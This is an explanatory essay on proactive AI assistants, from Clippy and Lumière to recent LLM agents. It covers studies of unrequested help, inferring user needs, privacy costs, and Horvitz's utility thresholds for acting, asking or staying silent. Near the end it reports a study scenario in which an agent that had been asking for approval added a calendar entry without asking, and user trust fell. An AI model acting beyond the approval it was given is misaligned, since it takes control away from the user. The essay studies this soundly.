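The assistant's behavior made more of a difference. In one task it answered questions about a text editor. In the other, participants chose and ranked things for a friend to pack for a trip abroad, and the assistant then criticized their ranking without being asked. People found it more intrusive and less worthwhile in the packing task, even though they changed most of the rankings it disagreed with. The researchers acknowledge that they varied the task and the initiative together, so either could explain the result. All three versions also had a voice and gave sensible help, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a face makes bad behavior worse, which Nass's explanation depends on.

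One experiment did find a drawback to giving a helper humanlike features. According to Mental Floss' *Study Investigates Why We Hate Digital Assistants Like Clippy*, players enjoyed a computer game less when the helper had such features than when it seemed mindless. The researchers' explanation was that a humanlike helper made players feel less autonomous, as if the achievement were not entirely their own. This makes sense for a game, where people want to succeed by themselves. It might also apply to writing a novel, but probably not to filling in an expense form.

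A character can also make people feel watched. Rickenberg and Reeves (2000) compared a character that monitored what users were doing with one that ignored them. According to Xiao and colleagues' summary, people with the monitoring character were more anxious and made more mistakes, though the effect depended on their personality. This matters especially for proactive assistants, because they have to monitor people to know when to help. A spelling checker also monitors every word, but nothing on the screen reminds the writer that it is doing so.

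Swartz's experiment supports the idea that a helper's appearance matters in combination with other things. People's responses depended on whether the helper appeared as a character, whether it followed ordinary etiquette or told jokes, and how the system or the users themselves labeled it. In The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, Swartz said the paper clip was both a bad idea and a good idea done badly. Swartz thought the paper clip's main fault was its offer to help with letters, and that a helper should follow human etiquette and leave users feeling in control. Both recommendations would also improve a helper with no face.

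People also disagree strongly about the same face. About half the participants in the 2004 experiment liked the talking head and half didn't. One called it "pretty friendly looking," and another thought it looked like a zombie. Xiao and colleagues found that how friendly or intelligent people found the assistant correlated with their opinion of its face, and had little to do with how competent it was. This is only a correlation, and people who disliked the assistant may have rated its face lower as a result. Several participants in the two Xiao studies also preferred the Office Assistant as a cat or a dog. One kept the cat purely for amusement and didn't want its help.

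### The same tests with language models

Since 2024, researchers have run similar comparisons with assistants built on language models, mostly for programming. These assistants give much better advice than any that Microsoft could ship in 1997, and most are text in a side panel with no character. If bad advice or the cartoon had caused the old annoyance, these assistants should not annoy users.

In *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), 65 students wrote code for 40 minutes. They spent half the time with an ordinary chat assistant that answered questions and half with a proactive assistant, based on GPT-4o, that also read their code and offered suggestions. Each suggestion appeared as a one-line summary that students could open or ignore. Each student tried one of three versions of the proactive assistant. The basic version waited at least 20 seconds between sets of suggestions. Another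 version could also show how a suggestion would change the code. The persistent version waited only five seconds, offered five suggestions at a time instead of three, and lacked some of the instructions that guided the content of the other versions' suggestions.

With all three versions, the students completed 12% to 18% more of the work, measured by the tests their code passed. But only 47% of those with the persistent version preferred it to ordinary chat, compared with 90% for the basic version and 80% for the preview version. Students with the persistent version called it "distracting" and "annoying."

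People used these same words about the paper clip, but this assistant had no animated character. All three versions used the same language model, one of the best of its day. So an assistant can annoy people simply by offering too much too often. The persistent version's suggestions may also have been somewhat worse because of the missing instructions, so frequency may not be the only cause.

The productivity gain is harder to attribute to initiative, because the proactive assistant could see the students' code and the ordinary chat assistant couldn't. One student called the ordinary assistant "pretty useless" because it knew nothing about the task. A chat assistant that could read the code but waited for questions might have produced much of the same gain, but Chen and colleagues didn't test one.

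*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating initiative. Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small programs with three versions of an assistant based on GPT-4. One version responded only to requests. Another also sent messages and edited the code on its own initiative. The third did the same, but used its own cursor and a small bubble to show where it was working, and kept its conversations next to the code they concerned. Participants' ratings of how aware the assistant was of their actions didn't differ significantly between versions, which suggests that the request-only version wasn't at the same disadvantage as the one in Chen's study.

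The gain in speed disappeared once that difference was reduced. The students took about 17 minutes per program whichever version they had, which matches the 2003 result. They spent about 19 seconds on each message from the proactive versions, compared with 35 for the request-only version. Pu and colleagues think the proactive messages may have taken less time because the help arrived when it was relevant. It could also be because people ask about difficult things, and the answers take longer to read than a suggestion about something simple.

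Students found unrequested help disruptive, which differs from the 2003 result, where unrequested suggestions didn't make the assistant seem more intrusive. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the disruption of the request-only version 1.6, the version with a visible cursor 3.8, and the version that acted without showing itself 4.6. One student felt as if they were "fighting against the AI." The amount and kind of initiative probably explain the difference between the studies. Xiao's assistant made about five spoken remarks and never changed the document, while Pu's intervened around ten times per program and could change the code while the student was working on it.

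Several students also worried about losing control of their programs or no longer understanding them. One said, "the more proactivity there was, the less ownership I felt." The humanlike helper in the computer game seemed to detract from the player's achievement, and this assistant, which had no face, did much the same by writing part of the program. Taking over people's work may therefore be enough to make it feel less like theirs, whatever the software looks like.

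Both studies gave students set tasks. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the software company JetBrains, followed 15 professional developers through five days of their own work. The researchers built a feature that suggested improvements to code, and they recorded what happened to its 229 suggestions. The developers found the feature easy to use, scoring it an average of 73 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. They took about 45 seconds to make sense of a well-timed suggestion, compared with 101 seconds for help they had requested. As in Pu's study, we can't tell how much of this difference arises because people request help with harder problems.

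This study is the best test so far of unrequested help for people who already know their job, a group that probably included many of the Office Assistant's critics. The developers didn't reject the help, but how often they took up a suggestion depended heavily on when it appeared, and suggestions were less useful when the assistant missed the design choices behind their code. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the product, and five days is too short to tell whether people would eventually switch the feature off.

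Programming suits this kind of help unusually well because a computer can check whether code works. *MindCopilot* (2026) tested proactive help with writing, which is closer to what people did in Word. Thirty people from universities and technology companies used four versions of an assistant, one that waited for requests and three that took the initiative. They preferred the proactive versions, especially the two that kept track of earlier work or adapted to the writer, and they finished sooner and switched between windows less when using them.

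*When May I Help You?* (2026) had less consistent results with a robot that helped groups solve puzzles. Among people who had used language models before, those with a robot that waited for requests solved the second puzzle in 581 seconds on average, while those with a proactive robot took 906. On the fourth puzzle, those with the proactive robot were faster, averaging 455 seconds against 666. People may need time to learn to work with a partner that interrupts. The puzzles may also have suited different kinds of help.

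The newer studies agree with the older ones that most people welcome unrequested help when it is relevant and there isn't too much of it. The shares are similar, at 12 of 15 in 2003 and 80% to 90% for the two quieter versions in Chen's study. The newer studies are less reassuring about bad suggestions. The students in 2004 tolerated an assistant that was irrelevant half the time, but irrelevance was one of the main reasons students in Chen's study gave for not wanting suggestions. Chen's students had to read the suggestions in a chat panel while trying to concentrate on harder work than the 2004 task of correcting a marked-up page.

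### Characters on newer assistants

Experiments on giving language-model assistants a face have had mixed results. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Training Tool in Clinical Psychology* (2026), 24 participants rated a talking avatar as more useful than a text chatbot. But the avatar came from HeyGen and the chatbot was ChatGPT, so the two differed in much more than the face. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) made a closer comparison, between a voice alone and a voice with a virtual human, and people rated the voice alone slightly higher. Trust averaged 7.5 out of 10 without the virtual human and 7.05 with it, a small difference given how much individual ratings varied.

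Users of a virtual-reality assistant that explained privacy policies were as divided as the students who saw Xiao's talking head. In *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* (2026), some felt uncomfortable talking to the avatar, while others found it more engaging and liked not having to read. People who have trouble reading may have a practical reason to prefer a talking avatar, and an average over all users would not show this.

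*Talking Surveys* (2025) cites Yee and others (2007) as showing that people tend to have more positive attitudes toward interfaces with humanlike faces. But BBC Science Focus' *We all hated Clippy the Microsoft Office assistant* describes a grocery-store robot with eyes and a friendly name that many shoppers called "creepy." Negative comments on Twitter rose most when the store threw it a birthday party. Shoppers also complained that it followed them and got in their way, which a robot without a face could also have done.

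An agent without a face can still seem to have a character if it takes the initiative. The students in Pu's study thought of the request-only assistant as a tool, but the two versions that spoke first felt more like a partner to them, even though one had no visible presence. In the robot study, the 14 people without experience of language models rated the proactive robot as more humanlike than the one that waited. So people may judge the manners of an agent with no face, and one that keeps offering what someone has already refused could seem rude even in plain text.

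Meta's Muse has an animated avatar, so at least one large company thinks a moving character is worth another try. If people keep using Muse, that will confirm what the fans of Microsoft's cat and dog already showed, that a character doesn't necessarily make an assistant fail. It won't show that the avatar helps, because Muse also offers better advice than Office could and an agent that can act in users' accounts. Many users might put up with an avatar they dislike to get those features. If people abandon Muse, the avatar will be only one of several possible causes.

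To find out, someone would have to change only the avatar. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes a tool that does this for commercial voice assistants by adding an avatar that moves with the assistant's speech, without changing the voice or the answers. Meta could run a larger test more easily than any university by giving a random half of new users Muse without the avatar and counting how many in each half turn off its suggestions.

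## Inferring what the user needs

People welcome help they didn't ask for mainly when it is relevant, so an assistant has to infer what someone is trying to do from what they do on screen. This is hard because the same behavior fits many goals. Someone who selects a column of numbers in a spreadsheet may want to add them up, chart them, delete them or paste them into an email. Someone who stops typing may be stuck, thinking or answering the door. People who don't know a program well often do things in a roundabout way that looks like a different task.

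### Experts who watched through the screen

When Horvitz and colleagues began designing Lumière, the research behind part of the Office Assistant, they first tested whether human experts could infer what users needed. In their Wizard of Oz study, people with different levels of skill worked through a set of Excel tasks, believing that an experimental help system was tracking them and would occasionally guess how to help. Experts in another room were actually watching their screens and typing the advice, which appeared on a second monitor. The experts could see the mouse and the typing, but couldn't hear the users and didn't know what the tasks were.

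The experts could work out people's goals, but with difficulty. They were typically unsure what the goal was and which help would be worth giving, and sometimes they recognized the goal only after a period of confusion.

Users knew the system was experimental, but they usually read its advice carefully and often took it seriously. Wrong advice often distracted them into trying the features it described, which made the expert think the guess had been right. Suppose a user wants to widen a column and the expert suggests making a chart. If the user opens the chart menu to see what the advice is about, the expert takes this as confirmation and gives more advice about charts. A modern agent that treats clicks on its suggestions as proof of interest could make the same mistake.

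The experts improved with practice. They offered advice less readily, broke it into small steps, and began it with phrases such as "if you are trying to do x." This wording lets users notice a wrong guess about their goal before they spend time on the advice.

Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, ran a similar study with 14 people who were exploring a public website of data on fatal police use of force. The hidden researcher had more information than Microsoft's experts, because participants said what they were thinking as they worked. Participants still took up only 38 of the 70 unrequested interventions. Khan and colleagues found that the other 32 often offered a recognizable kind of help that was badly timed or unwelcome, though the study wasn't designed to measure accuracy, and people can ignore good advice.

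### How Lumière made its guesses

Lumière needed a record of what users did, which Excel didn't provide. The researchers worked with the Excel team on a special version that reported events such as opening a menu, closing a dialog box or selecting a chart.

The researchers also wrote a small language for combining these events into patterns. A pattern could require certain events in a certain order, several events within a time limit, or no activity for some number of seconds. This let them define behavior such as "menu surfing" or a pause after scrolling. The time limits could adapt to each person's usual working speed, so that a slow worker wouldn't always look stuck.

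The study with human experts had shown which signs suggested that a person needed help: searching through menus, lingering over one part of a document, stopping suddenly, undoing what they had just done, or taking a long route to something that had a shortcut.

A Bayesian network then turned these patterns into probabilities. Such a network maps causes to effects, with numbers for how strongly each cause affects each effect, and software can use it to infer likely causes from the effects it observes. For example, a user is more likely to pause when they want help, but also when something unrelated to the task distracts them.

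Old evidence counted for less, because someone who searched the menus ten minutes ago has probably found the command or given up. For some clues, experts set how long the clue kept its full weight and how quickly it faded after that, for example with a half-life measured by how many actions the user had taken since.

Lumière ranked the 40 or so Excel problems it covered by how likely the user was to have each one. It separately estimated the probability that the user wanted help at that moment, which determined whether it offered any.

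An example with invented numbers shows how a long pause changes the probability that the user wants help. The real network used much more evidence. Suppose a user wants help at 10% of moments, so the odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that long pauses occur at 60% of the moments when the user wants help and 20% of the moments when they don't. A long pause is then three times as likely when the user wants help. By Bayes' rule, the pause multiplies the odds by three, giving 3 to 9, or a 25% probability.

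Now add a search through several menus, which occurs at 50% of the moments when the user wants help and 10% of the others. This multiplies the odds by five, to 15 to 9, or about 63%. (Multiplying both numbers in this way assumes that pauses and menu searches have no other connection with each other.)

Lumière treated a search from long ago as though it hadn't happened. Having no recent search is slight evidence against wanting help, since it is true at 50% of the moments when the user wants help and 90% of the others. It lowers the probability after the pause from 25% to about 16%. The result also depends heavily on how often the user wants help in general. For an expert who wants help at only 2% of moments, a pause and a fresh search together give a probability of about 23%.

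Lumière's probabilities came from experts' judgment, and Horvitz and colleagues give no figures for how often its guesses were right. The system also made little use of the meaning of what people wrote. It could detect that someone had selected a column and paused, but it couldn't use the column's heading to work out why.

### How well language models predict need

LLM agents can use the heading and also read the email in which a manager asks for a chart by noon, which makes clear what the selected column is for. We therefore expect them to identify goals much better than Lumière could. Several research groups have tested whether agents can also tell when someone needs help, and the results depend partly on who decides what counts as needing help.

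*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang et al., 2024) based its test on recordings of people coding, writing and doing everyday things on a computer. Human annotators judged whether a user would accept each suggested task, and the researchers trained a model to imitate those judgments. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang et al., 2026) recorded more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students, and counted people as needing help when they turned to an AI chatbot. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) used the answers of 15 people who marked whether they wanted help at 254 moments in their daily lives. *HALO* (Pei, Wang et al., 2026) had 20 annotators judge how ten models responded to AI-written scenarios involving email, calendars, chats and payments.

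The table below gives F1 scores for two of these tests. The F1 score combines the share of offers that people wanted with the share of needs that the system detected.

| Test | Who decided whether help was wanted | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Annotators, then a model that imitated them | F1 of 66%, with half of all offers unwanted |
| Tang and colleagues | Users, by turning to a chatbot | 64% of moments right without special training, against about 50% for guessing |
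| Zhang and colleagues | Users, by marking their own logs | F1 of 71%, against about 61% for always saying yes |
| Pei and colleagues | Annotators | 73% of responses acceptable |

An F1 score can make an assistant look better than it is, because a system that constantly offers help will catch every need. The best model in the 2024 test scored 66% this way, even though half of its offers were unwanted. Newer models do better. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 74% on the same test, with 34% of its suggestions being false alarms. GPT-4o's false-alarm rate had been 52%.

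The overall scores also don't show how much accuracy differs between people. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the model that scored 71% across all moments averaged only 45% when the researchers scored each person separately. When users wanted help, even the best model gave the same reason for it as they did only about 40% of the time. The test covered GPT-5 and models from the Qwen and Gemma families, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

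After Tang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 741 examples from their recordings of real behavior, it got 74% of moments right, up from 57%. Training on the same number of examples written by a language model raised it only to 62%. But their test measures when people went looking for help, and someone who is about to open a chatbot may still not want an assistant to speak first.

Liu and colleagues question whether a language model should make this decision, and propose a small model that works on a graph linking each event to the files, programs and web pages involved. Five edits of one file, for example, all connect to the same point. The small model ranked a moment that needed help above one that didn't about 74% of the time, compared with 67% for the best language model they tried in this role. It takes 14 milliseconds per event on a laptop, which matters for software that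 has to check all day.

However, the language models in that comparison were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that a graph beats the best models. Adding the graph model did improve the suggestions of all 14 language models tested, including Opus 4.7, but apparently more by pointing them to the relevant files and programs than by telling them when to speak. When the researchers removed the graph's decisions about when to speak and asked for a suggestion at every event, the average F1 score fell by 3 points. It fell by 9 when they kept those decisions but replaced the graph's list of relevant files and programs with random ones.

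### Knowing the task and knowing whether help is welcome

An assistant can be right about what someone is doing and wrong about whether they want help with it. Word's offer to help with letters failed this way, and newer systems still do.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ProAgent*, collected 92 hours of video, sound, movement and location data from 20 people who wore cameras in daily life. The participants watched their recordings and marked when they would have wanted help. The comparison systems often offered help as soon as they detected a product, a menu or a transit sign, even if the person showed no interest in it. The researchers' own system made fewer of these mistakes, but it gave bus times at stops that people were just walking past. It also offered to compare prices when people looked at products, which one participant wanted only for expensive things such as phones.

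In Pei and colleagues' study, 61% of the responses that annotators rejected came too early or did too much. The two best models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5, took no action about 30% of the time, while seven of the other eight took no action 5% of the time or less. The two models seem to have done better in large part because they left people alone at the right times.

Tang and colleagues conclude instead that the right moment to help is easier to predict than the right kind of help. Their results don't establish this, because a yes-or-no question about timing is much easier to get right by chance than a choice among several kinds of help. Models that were only prompted got the moment right at most 64% of the time and the kind of help at most 38%. The Llama model trained on their recordings reached 74% for the moment and 42% for the kind of help.

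Whether someone wants help will probably remain hard to predict, because it depends on things that may not be visible on a screen, such as whether they enjoy the task, want to learn it or are too tired to read a suggestion. People may not even know in advance that they will want help. Yang and colleagues note that someone might not mark a moment as needing a reminder to get up and move, but still welcome the reminder when it appears.

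Better inference should prevent most offers of help with the wrong task, but it removes only part of what made earlier assistants fail, because help with the right task can still be unwelcome. Feedback can help, but it leaves most of the problem. When Yang and colleagues' system used people's feedback on its earlier suggestions, false alarms fell by about 6%.

### What better guesses cost in privacy

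An assistant usually has to observe more to make better guesses. Zhang and colleagues asked 54 models multiple-choice questions about participants' preferences. The models averaged 35% correct with no information about the person and 47% with four to six weeks of that person's daily logs. Tang and colleagues found that models predicted better from several minutes of activity than from a few seconds. More data doesn't always help, though. Replacing a written description of the moment with photographs made several models much worse at predicting when people wanted help.

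Today's personal agents can read email, chats and other accounts. These contain some of the most sensitive things people write, as well as messages from people who never chose to use an agent.

Microsoft has already seen how people react to software that records too much. Its Windows feature Recall takes a picture of the screen every few seconds so that people can search for things they saw earlier. A proactive assistant that reads the screen needs much the same information, though Recall itself isn't one. According to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*, Recall nearly launched in 2024 with everything it recorded in an unencrypted database that any program on the computer could read. Microsoft withdrew it, rebuilt its security and released it again. A researcher then accessed the data with an ordinary Windows login, and Microsoft replied that the feature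 was working as designed.

Microsoft is testing an app that saves only what users choose, Frischholz reports in *Ohne Datenschutz-Desaster?*. This addresses the main objection, but the app would be much less useful to a proactive assistant, because users would have to know in advance what the assistant will need. It may not win over the critics either. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* quotes one who had "literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall."

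On December 4, 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said that training AI on private messages that agents read breaks European data protection law. KBY Technologies' *DPC* reports that several large companies have promised not to do this, but that the regulator didn't name them or say whether the promises are binding. This matters for predicting what users need because, in Tang and colleagues' study, real behavior was much better training material than invented examples. Tang and colleagues collected that behavior from volunteers, who could delete any screenshot, and filtered out banking and medical programs. An agent trained on such data may be worst at judging when people want help with their most private matters.

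It isn't clear how much observation people will accept. In *REMORA*'s (2026) survey of 50 people, 92% had at least slight concerns about privacy, but 64% answered "yes" or "maybe" to an assistant that listens to conversations with consent. Of Yang and colleagues' 20 participants, 85% said they would use the system in daily life, but they had already agreed to wear a camera. These survey answers may not predict much, since people in the Georgia Tech experiments were poor judges of whether they would like unrequested help.

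People may also agree to share their data without realizing what an AI can infer from it. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) reports a study in which people saw what an AI had inferred from their own phones. Afterwards, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions and 28% said they wouldn't. Thirteen people became more comfortable with sharing.

A single default setting is unlikely to suit everyone. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarizes a study by Wu and others in which 203 American adults set permissions for an imagined future assistant. Their choices varied widely, and the same person might share their location for one purpose and refuse it for another.

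Part of the loss of privacy is avoidable, because the software that decides when help is needed can run on the user's own device. Liu and colleagues' graph model takes up about 220 megabytes of memory, and Yang and colleagues' system can run on a laptop without sending anything to the cloud. But when Liu and colleagues' graph model detects a need, recent activity still goes to a language model, which may run on a company's servers. Local processing also doesn't protect other people who are recorded. Yang and colleagues suggest warning them with a visible light or a sound.

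People may also mind being observed less than being interrupted. In a second study, Khan and colleagues let 16 people choose separately what an assistant could observe and how much it could intervene. Participants could leave screen, speech and mouse tracking on while limiting the assistant to asking first or staying silent. Some also changed how they clicked, highlighted and spoke so that the assistant could follow them better. But the participants were looking at a public website on a researcher's computer, so they had little to hide and might choose differently for their own email.

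## Deciding whether to act, ask or stay silent

Whether an assistant should act depends on the possible consequences as well as how likely the person is to want help. A 30% chance may justify underlining a word, but sending an email on the same odds would be reckless. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) proposed weighing the possible benefits of acting against the possible harms, and researchers who work on LLM agents still build on it.

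### LookOut

Horvitz tried out these ideas in LookOut, which worked inside Microsoft Outlook, an email and calendar program. When a user opened a message, LookOut used its text to estimate the probability that the user would want to check the calendar or make an appointment. If it acted, it worked out the date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save. It calculated relative dates from the day the message was written, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's message meant today.

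LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead, depending on the probability that the user wanted help. In one mode, an animated character asked aloud whether the user wanted an appointment, and the user could answer "sure" or "go away." If the user didn't answer, the character made an apologetic gesture and vanished. It waited longer for an answer when the user was more likely to want help, or when the microphone picked up a "hmmm."

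In manual mode, LookOut never interrupted. Users could set it to show a red check mark on its icon whenever it would have acted, and they could hover over the icon to see what it would have done. This let them judge its guesses before letting it act on them.

### What the twelve principles are for

Horvitz lists twelve principles for this kind of software. One is that a service should be built only if it offers real value over what people can do by direct manipulation. Four concern whether to step in. The software should allow for uncertainty about what the user wants, consider whether the user is busy, compare the likely benefits and drawbacks of acting, and ask when the answer would settle something important.

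Another four limit the damage from wrong guesses, which Horvitz expects. People should be able to start or dismiss the service easily, and an offer they ignore should go away by itself. When the software is unsure, it should do less but do it correctly. People should also be able to correct or finish what it has done. The remaining three are about using the software over time. It should be polite, remember recent exchanges so that people can refer back to them, and keep learning.

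Good guessing covers only part of this list, as Word's offer to help with letters showed.

### The action threshold

Suppose an email says "Lunch on Thursday at noon?" and an assistant can put the lunch in the calendar. The user either wants this or doesn't, and the assistant either acts or stays silent, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good it is for the user.

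The numbers here are invented. Acting is worth 1 if the user wants the appointment and 0.2 if not. Silence is worth 0.4 if the user wanted help and 1 if they didn't. If p is the probability that the user wants the appointment, we can find the expected value of each choice by weighting its two outcomes by how likely they are:

- Acting: 1 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p
- Silence: 0.4 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − 0.6p

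As p rises, acting becomes more valuable and silence less so. They are equally valuable when p is about 0.57, which is the action threshold. If acting and silence are the only choices, the assistant should act above this threshold and stay silent below it.

The threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from missed help. Here, a false alarm is 0.8 worse than staying silent when the user doesn't want the appointment, and missed help is 0.6 worse than acting when they do, so the threshold is 0.8 ÷ 1.4. If the two losses are equal, the assistant should act whenever the user is more likely than not to want help. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as missed help, it should wait until it is 90% sure.

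How much harm an unwanted action or missed help does depends on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. An unwanted calendar window is less of a nuisance on a large screen, where it covers less of the user's work. Missed help is worse when the user is in a hurry, so the threshold falls.

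### Asking as a third option

The assistant could also ask, "Shall I add this lunch?" If the user wants the appointment, asking is slightly worse than adding it, because they have to answer. If they don't want it, a needless question is much better than an unwanted appointment. Suppose asking is worth 0.85 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

| Choice | User wants the appointment | User doesn't want it |
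|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Stay silent | 0.4 | 1 |

The expected value of asking is 0.8 + 0.05p, which hardly changes with the probability. There are now two thresholds, one between silence and asking and one between asking and acting. They move when the costs change:

| Case | Stay silent | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values as above | Below 0.31 | 0.31 to 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
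| A needless question is worth only 0.6 | Below 0.47 | 0.47 to 0.73 | Above 0.73 |
| A wrong action is worth −3 | Below 0.31 | 0.31 to 0.96 | Above 0.96 |

If needless questions annoy the user more, the assistant should ask less often, but it should also act without asking more often. If the value of a needless question is below 0.4, asking is never the best choice, and the assistant again needs only the single threshold of 0.57 to decide between acting and staying silent.

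The last row describes an action that nobody can undo, such as accepting the invitation in an email to an important client. Here the assistant must be more than 96% sure before it acts without asking. The value of −3 lies outside Horvitz's scale, but the thresholds depend only on the relative sizes of the gaps between the values. Adding 3 to every value in this case and then dividing by 4 would make the wrong action worth 0 and the right one worth 1 without changing either threshold.

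The example assumes a value for asking, but an agent can also calculate one. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much an answer would improve the agent's expected result, then subtracts a penalty for asking. With the original values and a probability of 0.5, the best choice without asking is silence, worth 0.7. A truthful answer would let the assistant choose correctly every time, worth 1, so the answer adds 0.3. The penalty is 0.15 or 0.2, depending on the answer, so the assistant should ask. At a probability of 0.05, silence is already worth 0.97, so the answer can add only 0.03 and the assistant should stay silent.

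Uncertainty alone is not enough reason for an agent to ask the user a question. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on this decision, notes that an answer has no value as information if it can't change what the agent believes, may do or would choose. For example, an agent booking the only flight that arrives in time doesn't need to ask which airline the user prefers.

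In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) also consider what happens if the user can correct the agent afterwards. A correction gives the agent much the same information as a reply to a clarifying question. In their question-answering test, when corrections took little effort, asking first often had no advantage over answering and letting the user object. Making an action easy to undo can therefore reduce the number of questions the agent asks as well as the harm from its mistakes.

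### Why most offers are unwanted when need is rare

Even a fairly accurate assistant can annoy people if they seldom want help. Suppose someone wants help at 5% of moments, and a detector catches 80% of those moments but also goes off at 10% of the others. Over 1,000 moments, it catches 40 of the 50 when the person wants help and goes off at 95 of the 950 when they don't. About 70% of its offers (95 of 135) are therefore unwanted.

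When this detector goes off, there is therefore only about a 30% chance that the person wants help. With the original values in the lunch example, an assistant should ask only if that chance is at least 31%, so here it should stay silent. If the person wanted help at 6% of moments, the chance would be 34%, and asking would be the best choice.

Detecting more of the moments when the person wants help barely reduces the share of unwanted offers. Even if the detector caught every such moment, 66% of its offers would be unwanted. If it instead cut its false alarms from 10% to 2% of the moments when the person doesn't want help, that share would fall to 32%. When need is rare, developers should usually work on reducing false alarms first, even if the assistant misses some chances to help.

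An assistant can overestimate how likely a user is to want help if such cases are too common in its training data. LookOut, Horvitz's email scheduling assistant, was initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of which called for a calendar. If only one in 20 messages in a real inbox did, a message that the classifier rated 80% likely to call for a calendar would have about a 17% chance of doing so. Horvitz describes no correction for this, although LookOut could also learn from each user's own mail, which would have helped.

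Test data can mislead in the same way. Liu and colleagues report that in Lu and colleagues' test of computer use, annotators rejected every suggestion at only about 14% of moments. An assistant that watches someone all day will probably find that no suggestion is welcome far more often, so its share of false alarms is likely to be higher than in the test.

### Whether anyone can measure the utilities

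A practical objection to Horvitz's method is that nobody knows whether the utility of an unwanted calendar entry is 0.2 or 0.5. But Horvitz points out that designers who pick a threshold directly are still making an implicit assumption about utilities. A designer who has an agent speak up once there is a 50% chance that the user wants help has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that a false alarm is exactly as bad as missed help.

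Designers also don't need to know every number, because the threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of two losses. They could ask people how many unwanted offers they would put up with for each useful one. Someone who answers "three" accepts a threshold of about 25%. LookOut let users enter either their own utilities or the two thresholds.

For some tasks, a computer can calculate the benefit of asking. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests agents on planning problems where some facts are missing from the records and known only to a human operator. Each problem has a measurable best plan, so a program can work out whether a question was worth asking without an annotator. But the calculation doesn't include how annoying the question is. It also works only where someone can score the result, which is possible for a delivery schedule but hardly for a condolence letter.

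The burden on the user remains the weakest part of the calculation. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, so the tenth counts no more than the first, and they acknowledge that this is a simplification. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) also use fixed penalties in *PRISM*. They note that in reality missed help does more harm near a deadline, and a false alarm does less harm when the user is visibly stuck.

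Estimates of the harm done by false alarms and missed help are also of little use without good probabilities. PRISM estimates both how likely the user is to need help and how likely they are to accept it. It requires a lower chance of acceptance when the user is more likely to need help. If false alarms and missed help are equally harmful, the minimum chance of acceptance is 53% when need is 90% likely, and 83% when need is only 20% likely.

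Fu and colleagues tried this rule on a small language model before training it to estimate the probabilities, and the F1 score was 70%. A fixed cut-off of 50% scored 81%. A cut-off based only on how bad each kind of mistake would be scored 47% and missed most of the moments when someone needed help. After they trained the model and corrected its probabilities, the full system scored 87%. Someone deploying an agent should therefore check whether its estimates are calibrated, so that, for example, about 70% of the offers it rates at 70% turn out to be wanted. If they aren't, a simple cut-off chosen by trial may work better than one derived from the estimates.

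### Whether the principles work

Xiao and colleagues, who ran the Georgia Tech experiments, objected in 2004 that none of Horvitz's heuristics "was empirically validated." This is a fair criticism of the 1999 paper, which includes measurements of how long people read a message before they were ready to schedule something, but no experiment comparing LookOut with a simpler assistant.

The objection doesn't affect the threshold calculation, which is arithmetic. If the utilities and probabilities are right, the choice with the highest expected value is best by definition. We need experiments to show whether people's actual utilities are stable enough for the calculation to be useful, and whether they prefer assistants that use it.

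After their 2003 experiment, Xiao and colleagues advised that agents should suggest actions "only when confidence is extremely high." This is good advice for an assistant that takes over the screen, but too strict for one that people can easily ignore. In a later experiment by the same researchers, participants tolerated spoken suggestions that were irrelevant half the time. Horvitz's rule can explain this, because it sets a lower confidence threshold for suggestions that are easy to ignore.

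The newer tests don't fully resolve the objection either. In Fu and colleagues' main test, three language models voted on whether each offer was welcome. Their verdicts matched seven volunteers' verdicts on 89% of 229 sampled events, which is reassuring about the scoring. But the volunteers judged records of a person's activity, and an offer that looks reasonable in a record may still irritate someone in the middle of writing a difficult paragraph.

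### Mistakes that add up

Horvitz's calculation treats each decision separately, but users remember the earlier ones. If an agent takes 50 actions and each has a 96% chance of being right, there is an 87% chance that at least one will be wrong. If the losses just add up, each action is still worth taking on average. But the calculation underestimates the harm of a mistake if it makes the next one worse, or leads the user to switch the agent off and lose all its future help.

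Some evidence suggests that mistakes have lasting effects. In one of Oh and colleagues' scenarios, an agent that had been asking for approval added a review session to the user's calendar without asking, though the session itself was fine. In such cases, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale, and it rose by only 1.27 points when an agent went back to behaving as the user wanted. The effect could be larger or smaller with someone's own calendar.

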